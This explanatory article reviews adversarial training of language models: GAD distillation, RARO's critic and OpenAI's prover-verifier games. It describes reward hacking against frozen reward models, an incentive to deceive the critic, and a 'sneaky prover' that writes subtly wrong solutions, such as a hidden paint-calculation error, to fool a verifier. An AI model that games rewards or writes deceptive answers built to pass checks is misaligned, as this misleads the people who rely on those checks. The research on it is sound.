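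As in image GANs, the student and the discriminator need to be well matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

GAD may also drop modes. Ye and colleagues tested this with a teacher that produced numbers from 0 to 9 in several clusters and a student that could represent only one cluster. Fine-tuning spread the student's outputs over the whole range, including numbers the teacher rarely produced, while GAD concentrated them in a part of the range that the student could match. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it may be one for a chatbot that has to give one good answer. Their evaluation scored each answer separately, so it does not show whether GAD's students gave less varied answers.

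### Why a discriminator that keeps learning is harder to exploit

To train many chatbots, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and freeze it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained only on the kinds of answer that existed at the time. As the chatbot changes, it may produce unusual answers that score highly without being better, a problem known as reward hacking.

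Suppose the teacher's answers are usually a little longer than the student's. A discriminator could learn to give longer answers higher scores. If it is then frozen, the student can keep raising its score by writing answers of 500 tokens, then 900, then 1,300. If the discriminator keeps training, the 500-token answers soon appear among its examples of the student's work. The teacher's answers are shorter than these, so the next updates lower the scores of overly long answers.

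Ye and colleagues observed something similar when they used a frozen discriminator as the reward. They first fine-tuned a student for one pass, then trained the discriminator on its answers for two passes. After about 300 steps of training against the frozen discriminator, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With GAD, training remained stable for thousands of steps, and they saw no sign of reward hacking.

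Updating the discriminator prevented the runaway growth, which supports the explanation, but GAD's students still wrote longer answers than the teacher. Ye and colleagues also selected saved models partly by whether their answers had an acceptable length. The experiment does not show whether the discriminator has to be updated at every step, or whether a better fixed reward model would have been enough. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a better fixed model can help. It uses adversarial training in the sense of robustness research and reports that the resulting reward models were harder to exploit, even though they stayed fixed while the chatbot learned.

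A learned discriminator also adds a step that can go wrong, the conversion of its scores into training signals. GAD subtracts the average of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation. If four answers score 1 and four score 3, the scores become −1 and +1. The same happens if four score 1.00 and four score 1.02, so a difference that may be only noise affects the student as much as a large one. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion as the main difficulty for methods like GAD. *SODA* (2026) proposes a "semi on-policy" alternative to GAD.

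### Learning to reason from expert answers

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents a method called RARO for tasks that have good examples but no such checker. In RARO, a model reasons in writing before it answers a question. A critic, the paper's name for the discriminator, then compares the answer with an expert's. The critic also reasons in writing, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

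For mathematics, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic therefore does best to declare a tie when it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. Without this option, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the model would receive 0 or 1 at random.

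These rewards also leave an incentive to deceive the critic. A correct answer to a mathematics problem should match the expert's and earn 0.6 for a tie. A wrong answer earns 1 if the critic mistakes it for the expert's, so it earns more on average than a correct one if it fools the critic more than 60% of the time.

Cai and colleagues trained one network in both roles at once, using a different prompt for each. In each round, half of the critic's examples came from new answers and half from a store of all earlier ones. They compared RARO with several other methods on three tasks. Countdown asks for a calculation that combines four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The third task was to write poems from short descriptions, and GPT-5 judged whether each result was better than a published poem.

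| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the model's own probability for the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

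RARO performed nearly as well as training with an answer checker on Countdown, but not on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes one calculation, whereas a critic often has to solve a DeepMath problem itself to know which answer is right. The poetry result is harder to interpret, because a model trained to get one language model to choose its poems may also learn what makes another choose them. Rewards on the poetry task also oscillated during training.

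The critic remained useful after training, unlike the discriminator of an ordinary GAN. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

RARO also shows that continued training alone does not keep a critic from being fooled. Without the store of old answers, the model cycled through a set of tricks, reusing old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. The critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, which left the model nothing to learn from. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath without the store and 41.3% with it. A critic that answered without reasoning first also ended up giving only ties.

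This critic writes out its reasons in English, but Cai and colleagues report that it is hard to extract a compact and stable set of criteria for what it rewards from them. They also report that it may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. They suggest distilling the critic into a simpler model with explicit criteria.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) presents a more readable alternative called PARED. It also alternates between training a discriminator and training the language model, but its discriminator works on a set of features whose weights a developer can inspect. A saved copy of the discriminator would show which features training rewarded when it was saved, which is more than a typical image discriminator shows. However, the discriminator can reward only what its features capture.

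Other work varies the source of the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an answer checker, which tests correctness, with a discriminator, which detects qualities of human answers that nobody specified in advance. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a jointly trained judge's score as the only reward.

### A game for answers that people can check

A discriminator that asks who wrote an answer rewards resemblance. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, designed a game at OpenAI that rewards answers a weaker system can check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and three roles:

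- The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- The sneaky prover tries to write an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely a solution is to be correct.

The two provers are one network that receives different instructions. In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get an incorrect one accepted. Kirchner and colleagues proved that this outcome corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, but their proof assumes provers with unlimited flexibility, so it does not guarantee that training real networks will reach that outcome.

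Training runs in rounds, each starting from the original weights. Each round first trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. It then freezes the verifier and trains the provers by reinforcement learning.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for that problem. If the score is 2 above average, the helpful prover earns 2 for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one, and the signs are reversed for the sneaky prover. Any solution with a below-average score earns −1, whether or not it is correct. This penalty keeps both provers writing in a convincing style. When Kirchner and colleagues instead prioritised correctness for the helpful prover and incorrectness for the sneaky one, the two provers soon developed recognisably different styles. They suspect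 that the verifier then learned to tell the styles apart instead of finding errors.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot over successive rounds. In one late example, two people need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and gets everything else right.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. In a related experiment, the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. With most verifier sizes, accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a judge resists exploitation better when it learns from the answers that exploited it. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training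 unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust, though better settings might have helped.

### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by giving 75 people 45 seconds for each one, and collected about 16,000 judgements. They started with a model trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*, people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones.

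The helpful prover's solutions became both more accurate and easier to check over the rounds. By the end, people could judge them as well as they could judge the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

They also report that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. This finding comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The whole study used one kind of easy problem with known answers, and it is uncertain whether the benefit would extend to subjects where nobody can supply correct answers for training.

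The legibility tax may arise partly because the prover's written steps must both help it find the answer and be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these two functions, and Kim and Lee (2026) did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only for correctness, then train a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's finished solution into a form that a weaker system can check.

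### A checkable answer and an explained model

A clear solution shows why an answer is right, but it may not show how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution without considering how the model reasoned, from explainability, which concerns the model's reasoning, whether correct or not. They argue that when the stakes are high, correctness matters more than understanding.

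For a single school mathematics problem, it is reasonable to check only the written solution, because a person who can confirm every line does not need to know which units did the arithmetic. With Kim and Lee's translator, the gap between the text and the computation is obvious, because the text that people check comes from a different network than the one that solved the problem. When a prover writes its own steps, they influence the answer because the model takes them as input as it continues. But they do not show how the weights turned one line into the next. GAN Dissection studies this kind of internal computation in networks that generate images of churches and trees.

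Someone who checks a model's answer also learns little about what the model would do in other circumstances. The helpful and sneaky provers share all their weights. A person who saw only the helpful prover's solutions could verify every one without discovering that the same network, given a different instruction, writes wrong solutions designed to pass inspection.
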